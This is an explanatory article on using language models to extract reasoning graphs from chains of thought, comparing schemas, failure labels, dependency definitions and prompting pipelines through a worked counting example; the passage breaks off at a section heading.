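# Extracting reasoning graphs from chains of thought with language models, and how reliable the extraction is

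## What is a reasoning graph, and why extract one from a chain of thought?

A reasoning graph divides a written argument into steps and shows which earlier steps each one uses. Here, the argument is a chain of thought, the text a language model writes in ordinary sentences and equations as it works towards an answer. People can draw these graphs by hand, but since 2025 researchers have often prompted a language model to do it because the texts have become long and numerous. The text is the *trace*, the model that wrote it is the *source model*, and the model that turns it into a graph is the *extractor*. The same model can be both the source model and the extractor.

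### Long traces, and what simple counts miss

Early chains of thought were a few sentences that led straight to an answer. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to work at length before they answer. The best-known public example is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and no supervised examples, and that its average response grew longer during training. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), and it began to reconsider its own steps and try other approaches. Training of this kind typically rewards the final answer, so a failed attempt along the way has little effect on the reward if that answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*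 (2025) describes a regular pattern in the traces of the finished model, R1. The model states the goal, works towards an interim solution, then re-explores or re-checks that solution several times before it finishes.

Length is an obvious thing to measure in a chain of thought, but the evidence on whether longer is better is mixed. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that models that write longer chains of thought tend to be more accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and compared traces only with others on the same question. This controls for difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers. Most models were more accurate in their shorter traces, and in traces where a smaller share of the text reviewed earlier work, although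 Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for review on mathematics. Neither result shows what any particular part of a trace was for, since a thousand words may hold one long derivation or three attempts, two of which the model dropped.

Another common shortcut is to count the word "wait", or a family of such words. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give good reason to distrust this count in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 models the word stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. Models mostly pick it up from training data that contain reasoning traces. The researchers also planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and had a model that does use the word continue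 them. "Wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of the cases without one. The word therefore carries some information about errors, but how much depends on the model and its stage of training.

The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that reopens the reasoning, before the model's probability for its answer jumps, from one that re-checks a result already reached. Word lists also differ between papers. The list in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) includes "but", "however" and "check", while *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) uses lists tailored to each model. For three closed models that do not expose the full trace, it counts words in summaries instead.

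The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, the count of reflection words rises with the difficulty of the problem. Kang and colleagues instead found every candidate answer in a trace and treated the text after the first one as reflection. They found more reflections on easier problems. Both results can be true, since a long trace will contain many uses of words like "but" whatever the model is doing. However, someone with only the word counts would probably have concluded that models re-check their answers more on hard problems. Over 90% of the reflections that Kang and colleagues found did not change whether the answer was correct.

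A more serious problem with keyword matching, as *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that a keyword does not identify the statement under review. In the paper's example, a model calculates a frequency of 1,000 Hz, writes "Wait, is that correct?", brings up another version of the formula, identifies it as the one it has already used, and keeps its result. The same four words could just as easily have introduced a correction. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the question refers to and what it led to.

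### An example, and the basic terms

Suppose someone asks a model how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model writes an eight-step trace.

| Step | Content | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Starts listing the numbers, then gives up | none |
| S2 | Finds 33 multiples of 3 | none |
| S3 | Finds 19 multiples of 5 | none |
| S4 | Says the answer is 33 + 19 = 52 | S2, S3 |
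| S5 | Notices that this counts multiples of 15 twice | S4 |
| S6 | Finds 6 multiples of 15 | S5 |
| S7 | Computes 52 − 6 = 46 | S4, S6 |
| S8 | Answers 46 | S7 |

Each row is a *node* of the graph. Each entry in the last column is an *edge*, an arrow from an earlier step to a later step that uses it. There are seven edges. S2 and S3 both point to S4, where the model adds their counts. S4 points to S5, where the model finds fault with S4, and S5 points to S6. S4 and S6 both point to S7, where the model subtracts, and S7 points to S8. S1 has no edges. The model began a list there and dropped it, and no later step uses it, so an extractor that labels failed steps should label S1 as failed.

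The graph is *directed* because its edges have a direction, and *acyclic* because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A graph with both properties is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If every arrow runs from earlier text to later text, the graph must be acyclic. In this graph, S4 feeds two later steps, and the two routes out of it (one direct, one through S5 and S6) meet again at S7, so the graph is not a tree.

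To decide where the arrows go, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues offer a practical test, which is whether a reader who sees only a step and its direct predecessors can understand and evaluate the step. S7 passes this test with S4 and S6 as its predecessors, because they supply the 52 and the 6. The test doesn't settle every arrow, since one could defend two more into S5, from S2 and S3, because those are the counts that overlap. Annotation schemes would also differ in how they label S4, because 52 is the correct sum, which S7 needs, but the wrong answer to the problem.

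Even so, the graph distinguishes traces that a count would not. Suppose S5 opens with "wait", and a second model gets 46 at the first attempt, writes "wait", checks the work and confirms it, also in eight steps. Both traces would have the same number of steps and uses of "wait", but only the first has a path from a withdrawn answer through a correction to the final one.

### Where the idea came from

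Graphs of this kind are older than reasoning models. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) wanted question-answering systems to show how an answer follows from known facts, where earlier systems had shown only a sentence or two of evidence. An entailment tree has facts at its leaves, intermediate conclusions above them and the answer at its root, and each conclusion must reasonably follow from the statements directly beneath it. Three trained annotators wrote 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. The average tree had 7.6 nodes and took about 20 minutes to produce, including a second author's review. These trees explain why an answer is correct but don't record how anyone found it, so a tree for the counting example would contain the counts and the subtraction but not the abandoned list.

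*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to number the facts in the question and cite the premises it used at each step by number, so that the reasoning could be checked. When the model was shown a whole chain of reasoning and asked whether it contained a mistake, it scored 52% on a set that was half valid and half flawed, because it approved nearly everything. It scored 57% when it checked one step at a time with all the premises in view, and 69% when it saw only the cited premises, so much of the gain came from knowing which premises mattered. GPT-3.5 is an old model and its scores are of historical interest, but the edges linking premises to steps are still worth extracting because they identify the small part of a long text that bears on a given step.

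A model can make mistakes when it cites the premises a step uses. In one chain about rainfall, the model subtracted April's shortfall from March's total and got the correct answer, but cited only the shortfall.

Linguists have long annotated the structure of texts written by people. Rhetorical Structure Theory joins neighbouring clauses into a tree according to how they relate, for example as cause or condition. The Penn Discourse Treebank marks relations in news articles with the help of connectives like "but" and "therefore". Argument mining looks for claims and premises in essays, and for how they support or attack each other. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the 2025 preview, explains why these schemes fit traces badly.

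One problem is that the older schemes make little provision for passages that check a sum or try another method, because authors usually cut these from edited prose. Another is that an essay can state its claim first and defend it afterwards, whereas a model generates text from left to right, so each step can draw only on earlier text. Rhetorical Structure Theory also requires links that can be drawn as arcs above the text without crossing. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that they would have to delete about 42.6% of the edges in their graphs to meet that condition. The counting example breaks it once the question is added as a node, because the arrow from the question to S3 crosses the arrow from S2 to S4.

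Language models now extract these graphs because the graphs are so large. On AIME problems, the traces of one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, came to 455.6 nodes on average. At the pace at which people wrote entailment trees by hand, a graph that large would take about 20 hours, though the comparison is rough because writing a tree is different work from annotating an existing text. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand and left 1,260 to language models. The graphs are also sparse. The average node has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges, so in a trace of 456 steps, fewer than a thousand of the more than 100,000 possible pairs are linked. The extractor has to find those links by prompting a model. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025), for instance, has a model group paragraphs into steps and then decide whether each step supports, contradicts or is independent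 of each later one.

### Graphs built from hidden states

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning graph" for a different kind of graph, which they build from the source model's internal activations, or hidden states, without asking a model to interpret the text. They split each trace at line breaks and average the hidden states over each line. They then pool the lines from all the questions in a dataset and group them into 200 clusters by similarity. Each cluster is a node. For example, one contains lines that do additions, another contains multiplications, and another contains lines that begin with "wait". The edges follow the order in which a trace visits the clusters.

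This method would produce a different graph for the counting example. It would draw an arrow from S1 to S2 because S2 comes next, even though S2 does not depend on S1. It would not draw one from S4 to S7 unless S4's cluster were directly followed by S7's elsewhere. If S4 and S7 fell into the same cluster, as two lines of simple arithmetic might, the path would return to a node it had already visited and form a cycle. Minegishi and colleagues deliberately count such cycles. On AIME 2024, using a late layer, they found at least one cycle in 93% of the graphs from a reasoning model and in 33% of those from its base model.

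That is evidence about how often a model returns to similar internal states, not about which statements support which. A cycle does not show that the model corrected anything. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for closed models. Prompted extraction needs only the trace, but the developer must release it in full rather than as a summary.

### What a graph read from the text can answer

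A reader of the counting example's graph might want to know what the text says, whether its steps are correct, or what caused the model to answer 46. A graph extracted from the text directly answers only the first question. For example, it shows that S7 takes its 52 from S4, which the reader can check by rereading the two steps.

Correctness has to be judged separately from the structure of the graph. If the model had stopped at S4, the graph would have been tidier than the real one, with two counts leading to a sum and no failed correction or detour, but the answer would have been wrong. Wrong steps can also lead to a right answer. Ling and colleagues report a chain in which GPT-3.5 put the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die at 1/3 and the chance of two even rolls in a row at 1/12. Both are wrong (the true values are 1/2 and 1/4), but their difference is the right answer, 25%. Labelling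 failed steps does not solve the problem, because the label marks lines of work that the model abandoned. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace can end in a wrong answer with every step labelled successful.

The graph doesn't show whether S5 changed the answer the model was going to give or the model was already going to answer 46 when it wrote S4, because the text would be the same in both cases. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues compared the edges in their graphs with a measure of influence between steps, which they took from inside the source model. The measure predicted the edges little better than a rule that links each step to the ones just before it.

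## What should count as a step, a failure and a dependency?

The counting example was already divided into eight steps, with seven arrows between them. An extractor has to divide the trace and draw the arrows itself, following a *schema*, a set of rules for what counts as a node or an edge and which labels each may have. Researchers have published at least ten schemas since 2025, and different schemas can produce quite different graphs from the same trace.

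### From two colours to 22 labels

Feng and colleagues use a simple schema. Each distinct reasoning step is a node, colored blue if it succeeded and pink if it was a failed attempt. An unlabeled arrow runs from A to B if B used information from A. Their main measure is the *Failed-Step Fraction*, the number of failed nodes divided by the total number of nodes.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single kind of arrow, which links a step to its premises, and calls the result a PARC. This format suits tidy worked solutions, where nearly every step derives something, but it suits long traces less well because a premise link can't describe a plan or a change of mind.

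Two other schemas turn the trace into a tree. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, which cuts a trace into "thoughts" at phrases like "Wait" and "Alternatively". A thought's depth in the tree depends on its stage in the solution, and the link to it has one of four labels: continuous logic, exploration, backtracking or verification. In *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each node is a partial solution. A second layer records the order in which the trace visits the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. When a model goes back to check an earlier result, ReJump records a move but adds no node.

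*Thought Anchors* (2025) gives each sentence one of eight roles: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty, consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. Its links between sentences come from a causal measurement on the source model, not from reading the text.

ReasoningFlow, the schema of Lee and colleagues, has the most labels. The three main node labels are Reasoning for inferences and calculations, Planning for statements of what to do next, and Reflection for comments on earlier steps. Five others are Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion, and a ninth, Context, covers the text the user supplied. There are 14 edge labels. Some describe how a step follows from premises or carries out a plan, and others what prompted a plan, such as a wish to verify something. A third group records whether a comment on a step is positive,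 negative or uncertain. The last two, "support" and "attack", link statements that agree or conflict, often far apart in the trace.

Most of these schemas were developed for mathematics and science questions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) use one designed for agents that run experiments and simulations. They label each step as a hypothesis, evidence, a test, a judgment, a belief update or a commitment to a hypothesis, and draw an arrow wherever one step depends on or refers to another. When an agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, the graph contains a loop.

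| Schema | Unit | Node labels | Edge labels | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, two colours | Distinct reasoning step | 2 | None | Directed graph |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, PARC | Step of a worked solution | None | None | Directed acyclic graph |
| Jiang and colleagues, LCoT2Tree | Text between cue phrases | None | 4 | Tree |
| Zeng and colleagues, ReJump | Partial solution | None | 3 (on moves) | Tree plus a path over it |
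| *Thought Anchors* | Sentence | 8 | None | Directed acyclic graph |
| Lee and colleagues, ReasoningFlow | Sentence or clause | 8 | 14 | Directed acyclic graph |
| Ríos-García and colleagues, scientific agents | Step of an agent's run | 6 | None | Directed graph, loops allowed |

A tree can't show that a step depends on two earlier steps, because each node has only one parent. In the counting example, a tree has to either leave out one of the two arrows into S4 or put the counts in a line, S2 to S3 to S4, which wrongly shows the second count depending on the first. Trees better suit puzzles like the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because each position follows from one earlier position.

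LCoT2Tree also has difficulty with corrections. Suppose the solution has three stages: counting the multiples of 3, counting the multiples of 5, and combining the counts. S4 belongs to the third stage, as does S5, which is an objection to S4. Under the rules of Jiang and colleagues, a thought that is no deeper than the one before it starts a new branch from the most recent node one stage up. S5 would therefore attach to S3, next to S4, and only the label on its branch would indicate that it might be about S4.

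Some schemas allow cycles. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) labels each dependency as inference, background, observation, meta-reflection or repetition, and scores its strength from 0 to 10. It then merges steps that repeat the same content, so a trace in which the model states 52, doubts it and states it again becomes a loop. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws an arrow from a check back to the step it checks. Under these rules, a cycle means that the model returned to earlier content, which is different from circular reasoning.

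### Where one step ends

An example from Lee and colleagues is a good test of any rule for dividing a trace: "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half is a conclusion and the second half is a plan to check it.

With paragraph-sized units, the sentence ends up in the same node as the calculation before it. The rules of Banfi and colleagues cut at words like "Therefore", but they would probably have the same effect because they also merge any fragment shorter than 100 characters, and this sentence has 53. If the unit is the sentence, as in *Thought Anchors*, the extractor has to choose whether to label the conclusion or the check. ReasoningFlow cuts the sentence in two, labels the halves Reasoning and Planning, and joins them with a "verify" edge.

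A step such as "x should be 17" can be false, so it needs to be distinguished from one such as "I should double-check", which makes no claim. Lee and colleagues found that classifiers trained to flag wrong steps placed between 24% and 51% of their flags on Planning or Reflection nodes, which make no claim that could be wrong. They also object to the checking label in *Thought Anchors* because it covers every sentence of a re-check, including calculations, so the label alone doesn't show whether a sentence contains anything to verify.

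The choice of unit also changes any statistic that counts steps. In the counting example, the same trace can have three different Failed-Step Fractions. With the original eight steps, of which only S1 (the abandoned list) failed, the fraction is 1/8, or 0.125. If the extractor splits S1 into two failed nodes, the fraction is 2/9, or 0.22. If it keeps S1 whole but merges S5, S6 and S7 into one step, the fraction is 1/6, or 0.17.

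Using smaller units doesn't remove the problem, because reasoning has no natural smallest piece. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) treat a step's conclusion as the node and its justification as the edge, and they acknowledge that there is more than one way to make this split. They note that earlier work mostly defined steps by rules of thumb, and they instead allow one conclusion per step. This rule suits the finished solutions they study, but it doesn't apply to the second half of the test sentence, which has no conclusion. Even with ReasoningFlow's detailed guide, annotators disagreed about some sentences. One such sentence was a remark that the midpoint formula would give a point's coordinates, which one annotator read as reasoning and another as a plan.

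### Four meanings of failure

Feng and colleagues mark abandoned steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues look for false ones. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish errors that a step introduces (*native errors*) from errors that it inherits (*accumulation errors*). Lee and colleagues call these *direct errors* and *propagated errors*, and add a category for steps that are deliberately false.

| Kind of failure | Question to ask | Example |
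|---|---|---|
| Abandoned step | Did the model drop this line of work? | S1, the unfinished list |
| Direct error | Is the step wrong although its premises are right? | "The answer is 52", in S4 |
| Propagated error | Does the step follow correctly from a wrong premise? | 33 + 20 = 53, if S3 had found 20 multiples of 5 |
| Deliberately false assumption | Did the model suppose this in order to refute it? | "Suppose there is a largest prime number" |

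A step can count as a failure because the model abandons it or because it contains an error, and one can happen without the other. The model abandons S1, but every number it listed there may well have been correct. When the model makes a direct error and never notices, it doesn't abandon the step, and the answer may depend on it.

Premise links are most useful for telling direct errors from propagated ones. Once a judge has marked the steps that are wrong in themselves, a program can follow the links to find the steps that are otherwise sound but depend on them. Models do this poorly without the links. Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, solutions to school word problems that ended in a wrong answer. It identified 13% of the propagated errors when it worked from the whole solution so far, and 45% when it first picked out each step's premises and worked from those.

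However, the rule mislabels correct steps in the counting example. S4 gets a wrong answer from two correct counts, so it is a direct error. S7 correctly subtracts 6 from 52, but the rule labels it a propagated error because it uses S4. S8, the correct final answer, gets the same label because it uses S7. S4 makes two claims, a correct sum and a wrong answer, and S7 needs only the sum. An extractor that gave each claim its own node would avoid the problem. One that kept S4 whole would have to label it either right or wrong, and neither label fits both claims.

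S4 also makes the Failed-Step Fraction ambiguous. If only S1 counts as failed, the fraction is 1/8. If S4 counts too, because the model withdrew its answer, the fraction is 2/8. The lower figure fits the idea of an abandoned branch better, since a later step reuses the 52. But Feng and colleagues told their extractor only that pink is for failed attempts, so an extractor could reasonably colour S4 pink.

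This could easily change a result. One way Feng and colleagues use the fraction is to pick the trace with the lowest value from 64 traces on the same problem. Suppose another trace has ten steps, two of them clearly abandoned, for a fraction of 0.2. The counting trace ranks ahead of it if its own fraction is 0.125, but behind it if the fraction is 0.25.

Deliberately false assumptions fit the two colours even less well. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something, derives an absurdity and drops the assumption, but the proof depends on having made it. Working through cases is similar. If x must be 4 or 6, showing that 4 is impossible is half of the solution, even though the trace then abandons 4. Colouring the refuted case pink would count necessary work as failure. In their 1,260 machine-annotated traces, Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns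 that they associate with searches through cases. Their Assumption label marks the start of a stretch where each step's validity depends on the assumption, so a reader can judge those steps separately from ordinary mistakes.

In a scientific agent's trace, the failure may be a missing arrow. Ríos-García and colleagues look for evidence that an agent gathered and then ignored, and for hypotheses that it never tested. They report ignored evidence in 68% of traces from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which newer models have since overtaken. The evidence may be sound and relevant, but no later step depends on it. An extractor that overlooks a real arrow will therefore report a failure that never happened. In the two-colour graph, by contrast, a missing arrow doesn't change the Failed-Step Fraction.

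### What a step depends on

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, give an exact definition of the earlier steps that support a later one. Call the problem q and the steps A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, in the order in which the model wrote them. For a set S of steps, the notation q; S ⊢ Aᵢ means that the content of Aᵢ is locally derivable from the problem and the steps in S. The support of Aᵢ, written σ(Aᵢ), then satisfies

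σ(Aᵢ) ∈ min⊆ { S ⊆ {A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁} : q; S ⊢ Aᵢ }

The braces contain every set of earlier steps that is enough to derive Aᵢ, and min⊆ keeps only the sets with no smaller subset that is also enough. The final answer Y has a support σ(Y) of the same kind, which may include any of the n steps.

The sign ∈ means that σ(Aᵢ) is one of possibly several minimal sets. In the counting example, S7's result of 46 follows from {S4, S6}, which supplies 52 and 6, and also from {S2, S3, S6}, which supplies 33, 19 and 6. Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal, and two careful extractors could draw different arrows into S7 without either making a mistake.

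The word "locally" is also needed, to limit how far one derivation may go. Without that limit, no step would need support from earlier steps, because everything true in the trace follows from the question alone if the reader does enough arithmetic. The definition leaves the limit to the judgement of whoever applies it.

Mukherjee and colleagues define premises in nearly the same way, but the premises together must be enough to *verify* a step. Lee and colleagues, who adopt the idea for ReasoningFlow, take this to mean enough to tell whether the step is right or wrong. The difference matters for false steps, such as the claim that the answer is 52. Under Lee and colleagues' reading, this claim has premises, because S2, S3 and the question are enough to show that it is wrong. Read literally, Liu and colleagues' definition gives the claim no support, because it can't be derived from any set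 of correct steps.

Both definitions are about what would suffice, whereas the rule of Feng and colleagues is about what the text used. For S7 the text settles the matter. The model wrote 52 − 6, so it used S4 and did not go back to the separate counts. (Whether the source model's computation really relied on S4 is another matter, which Liu and colleagues call predictive dependence and measure separately.)

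The two ideas also give different results for S6, where the model finds that there are 6 multiples of 15. That follows from the question alone, so σ(S6) is the empty set. But the model only counted the multiples of 15 because it had noticed the double counting in S5, so a rule based on use would keep the arrow from S5 to S6. Without that arrow, S5 has no outgoing arrows. Liu and colleagues divide steps into those that reach the answer and those that are off the path, and S5 would be off the path along with the abandoned list, even though the model might have answered 52 without it. ReasoningFlow can keep the connection because it has edges for what prompted a plan as well as for premises.

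Li and colleagues apply sufficiency most extensively, since they want to know how much of a trace was necessary. When a check rejects a step, they add a shortcut from the step before the rejected one to the step after the check. In the counting example, the shortcut would run from S3 to S6 and skip S4 and S5. GPT-5 then judges whether the answer follows from the remaining steps, and it might well accept them, since they still include 33 and 19. The shortened trace would give a fair estimate of how short the solution could have been but a poor record of how the model got there, because the 52 in S7 came from S4.

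Ordinary arrows also don't show whether a step needs all of its predecessors or only any one of them. Suppose the model had also counted the 53 numbers below 100 that neither 3 nor 5 divides, and subtracted them from 99 to get 46 again. S8 could then rest on either calculation, but the two arrows into S8 would look just like the two arrows into S7, which needs both S4 and S6. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by drawing a single arrow from the set {S4, S6} to S7, which makes their graph a *hypergraph*.

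Conventions can settle some of these choices. For example, when several nodes have the same content, annotators using ReasoningFlow draw the arrow from the earliest one. Such rules should make two extractors more likely to agree, but the choices are still partly arbitrary.

### How much detail is worth having

The best argument for a rich schema is that unlabeled arrows mix up very different relations. S4 has one arrow to S5, which points out a mistake in it, and another to S7, which builds on it. Without labels the two arrows look the same, so a program that traced errors along them would wrongly mark S5 as a propagated error. ReasoningFlow can label the first arrow "negative" and the second "infer". Studying how errors spread through a long trace requires this distinction or a similar one.

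On the other hand, every extra label adds another chance of error. Mukherjee and colleagues began with separate labels for mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies, found that models often confused them, and merged the two. In ReasoningFlow, a mistake about a node tends to cause a mistake about an edge, because a node's type restricts which edges may enter it. Some of the most interesting labels are also rare. Assumptions make up 2.8% of the nodes and examples 1.1%, so a few errors can distort their counts. Cost matters too. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 on model fees for their 1,260 traces.

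A detailed graph has labels that cannot be recovered from a graph without them, but dropping those labels does not always produce a simpler schema's graph. A ReasoningFlow graph without its labels still has arrows for plans and comments, which a PARC graph does not have. Edge counts from different schemas are therefore not comparable.

Lee and colleagues say that many uses don't need the full set of labels. Someone who only wants to separate reasoning from commentary, for instance, can use the node labels alone. The Failed-Step Fraction needs just one label, and a written rule about withdrawn answers that later steps reuse would probably improve it more than extra labels would. The two-colour instructions have no such rule, so each extractor has to decide whether S4 failed.

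## How is a model prompted to produce the graph?

An extractor can write the whole graph in one reply, or a program can assemble it from many small replies. Feng and colleagues produced their two-colour graphs with one short prompt per trace. The ReasoningFlow pipeline, built by Lee and colleagues, calls a model hundreds of times for a long trace. The choice affects how much a graph costs to produce and which of its mistakes people can find afterwards.

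### One prompt

Feng and colleagues gave each trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched off, and asked for a diagram in Graphviz, a program that draws graphs from short text descriptions. One line names a node, and another, such as `s2 -> s4`, draws an arrow. The researchers suspect that models write this code well because their training data contained a lot of it. They did not give Claude the correct answer to the problem or ask it to judge the trace's answer.

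For the counting example, a reply that follows the instructions could look like this:

```dot
digraph trace {
  rankdir=TB;
  node [style=filled, fillcolor=lightblue];

  problem [label="How many integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?"];
  s1 [label="Start a list, then give up", fillcolor=lightpink];
  s2 [label="33 multiples of 3"];
  s3 [label="19 multiples of 5"];
  s4 [label="33 + 19 = 52"];
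  s5 [label="Multiples of 15 count twice"];
  s6 [label="6 multiples of 15"];
  s7 [label="52 - 6 = 46"];
  answer [label="Final answer: 46"];

  problem -> s1;  problem -> s2;  problem -> s3;
  s2 -> s4;  s3 -> s4;
  s4 -> s5;  s5 -> s6;
  s4 -> s7;  s6 -> s7;
  s7 -> answer;
}
```

Successful steps are light blue and failed attempts are light pink. `rankdir=TB` only makes the drawing run from top to bottom. Feng and colleagues also require a node for the problem and one for the final answer, because several of their statistics measure paths between the two. S8 serves as the answer node here, but the problem node has to be added, which brings the total to nine. A program that counts every node would therefore compute a Failed-Step Fraction of 1/9 instead of 1/8.

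The extractor must include every attempt, including failed ones, and must not reorder the reasoning. A model that condenses a text tends to leave out failed attempts, and if it left out `s1`, the Failed-Step Fraction would drop to zero. If it moved the count of the multiples of 15 ahead of the addition, the correction would disappear. The prompt also calls for one node per distinct step, but the extractor has to decide what "distinct" means.

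An arrow from A to B means that B uses information or insight from A. When an attempt fails, the arrow to the new attempt must come from the starting ancestor, which is the point where the two attempts diverge, rather than from the dead end. In the example, the model gives up its list in S1 and begins to count in S2. Both attempts began from the problem, so the arrow into `s2` comes from the problem rather than `s1`, even though S2 follows S1 in the text.

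A mistake here would not change the Failed-Step Fraction, since it changes no colours, but it would make the abandoned list one of the answer's premises. If the arrows to both counts came from `s1`, every path from the problem to the answer would pass through the dead end. The shortest path, which Feng and colleagues use to measure the depth of the reasoning, would grow from four arrows to five.

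Knowing where a failed branch starts matters even more for cutting it out of the trace, which Feng and colleagues did in one experiment. They extended the prompt for this, asking the extractor to also quote the opening words of each step and name, for each pink node, the most recent blue node from which the failed path diverged.

The two parts of the arrow rule can conflict. Suppose the model abandons its list, remarking that listing takes too long and counting would be faster. The first part of the rule then requires an arrow from S1 to S2, because the failed attempt produced an insight that the model used to choose its next method, but the second part forbids that arrow. Lee and colleagues made the opposite choice for ReasoningFlow, where a "backtrack" edge runs directly from an abandoned plan to its alternative. This works because the edge is labeled, so a program that looks for premises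 can skip it. Without edge labels, the branching rule is probably the better choice.

The prompt has no rule against indirect links. S7 gets its 52 from S4, but that 52 includes the 33 from S2, so an extractor could reasonably decide that S7 also uses S2. An extra arrow from `s2` to `s7` would reduce the shortest path to three.

### A pipeline of small questions

Lee and colleagues found that when a model divided a whole trace into steps in one go, some steps did not match the text and others ran to more than 10,000 characters. Their pipeline therefore starts with a program, rather than a model, that cuts the trace at blank lines, but only where the text before the blank line ends in a full stop and the text after it starts with a capital letter. A block of equations with blank lines inside it stays whole.

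A model then divides each piece into steps. Most of the instructions are about which sentences to split in two. A sentence that states a general fact and then a result becomes two steps, but one that gives the result before the reason stays whole. For example, "Since every third number is a multiple of 3, there are 33" would probably become two steps, while "There are 33, since every third number is a multiple of 3" would stay as one. This is probably because every arrow in ReasoningFlow has to run forwards through the text, and an arrow from a later reason to an earlier conclusion would run backwards.

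Next, the extractor labels all the nodes in a single call, using definitions and examples of each type. The list of labels omits Conclusion because Lee and colleagues found that the extractor sometimes identified no conclusion, even though their instructions required at least one. They ask about conclusions in a separate pass over the labelled nodes instead. In the counting example, the extractor should pick S8 and probably S4, since the label also covers intermediate answers and the model offered 52 as its answer.

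Edges come last. The extractor gets one query per node, which asks for the smallest complete set of earlier nodes that this node needs, with a label for each link. The query offers only the edge labels that a node of that type can receive. The label "positive", for example, can only enter a Reflection. The reply is in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and for S8 it might be:

```json
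[
  {"source_node_id": "S7", "label": "infer"},
  {"source_node_id": "S4", "label": "attack"}
]
```

The "attack" edge is not among the seven arrows of the original example. Under ReasoningFlow's guide, annotators link each conclusion to every earlier conclusion about the same question, using "support" if the two agree and "attack" if they don't. This rule applies only if the extractor marked S4 as a conclusion in the previous pass. If it did not, it would have to recognise 46 as an explicit correction of 52, which the guide also labels "attack".

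The edge prompt also includes a hint that source nodes are mostly close to the node in question, except for restatements and links between claims that agree or conflict. This is true of most traces and probably prevents some mistakes, but it could also lead the extractor to miss a premise from much earlier in the trace.

With separate stages, each can use a different model. Lee and colleagues used Gemini Flash, a cheaper Google model, for the nodes and the larger Gemini Pro for the edges, because each had scored best at its task. Researchers can also inspect the list of steps before generating any edges. With a single prompt, the extractor makes all these decisions at once, and it is hard to tell from a bad graph where the extraction went wrong.

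### Three ways to ask for edges

The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that an edge could join. Lee and colleagues considered asking the model for all the edges at once, for the incoming edges of one node at a time, or about one pair of nodes at a time.

| Request | Calls for 100 steps | Output per call | Total output |
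|---|---|---|---|
| All edges at once | 1 | 130 to 200 edges | 130 to 200 edges |
| Incoming edges of one node | 100 | 1 or 2 edges on average | 130 to 200 edges |
| One pair of nodes | 4,950 | 1 label | 4,950 labels |

The edge counts in the table assume graphs as sparse as those of ReasoningFlow, with 1.3 to 2.0 incoming edges per node.

A single call takes the least compute, but the extractor has to write a long list while keeping track of 100 steps. Questions about single pairs are short and simple, but nearly all the answers would be "no link". A more serious problem is that the extractor can't identify the smallest sufficient set of premises without seeing the candidates together. For example, S7 computes 52 − 6. Asked about each pair separately, an extractor might well link S7 to S2, S3, S4 and S6, since all four relate to 46. But S2 and S3 are redundant once S4 is in the set, which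 the extractor can't tell from one pair at a time.

Asking about one node at a time allows this and keeps each reply short. Following Mukherjee and colleagues, Lee and colleagues chose it to balance quality and cost, but they give no scores for the other two methods. The drawback is that the extractor has to reread the earlier steps for every node. Their first pass used 442 million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and 12.3 million output tokens, a ratio of 36 to 1. Doubling the length of a trace doubles the number of queries and roughly doubles the input to each, so the cost roughly quadruples.

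The 1,260 traces contain 247,700 steps, so one edge query per step comes to about a quarter of a million queries. Asking about every pair of steps separately would have taken at least 24 million.

### Confidence scores, merged steps and stage numbers

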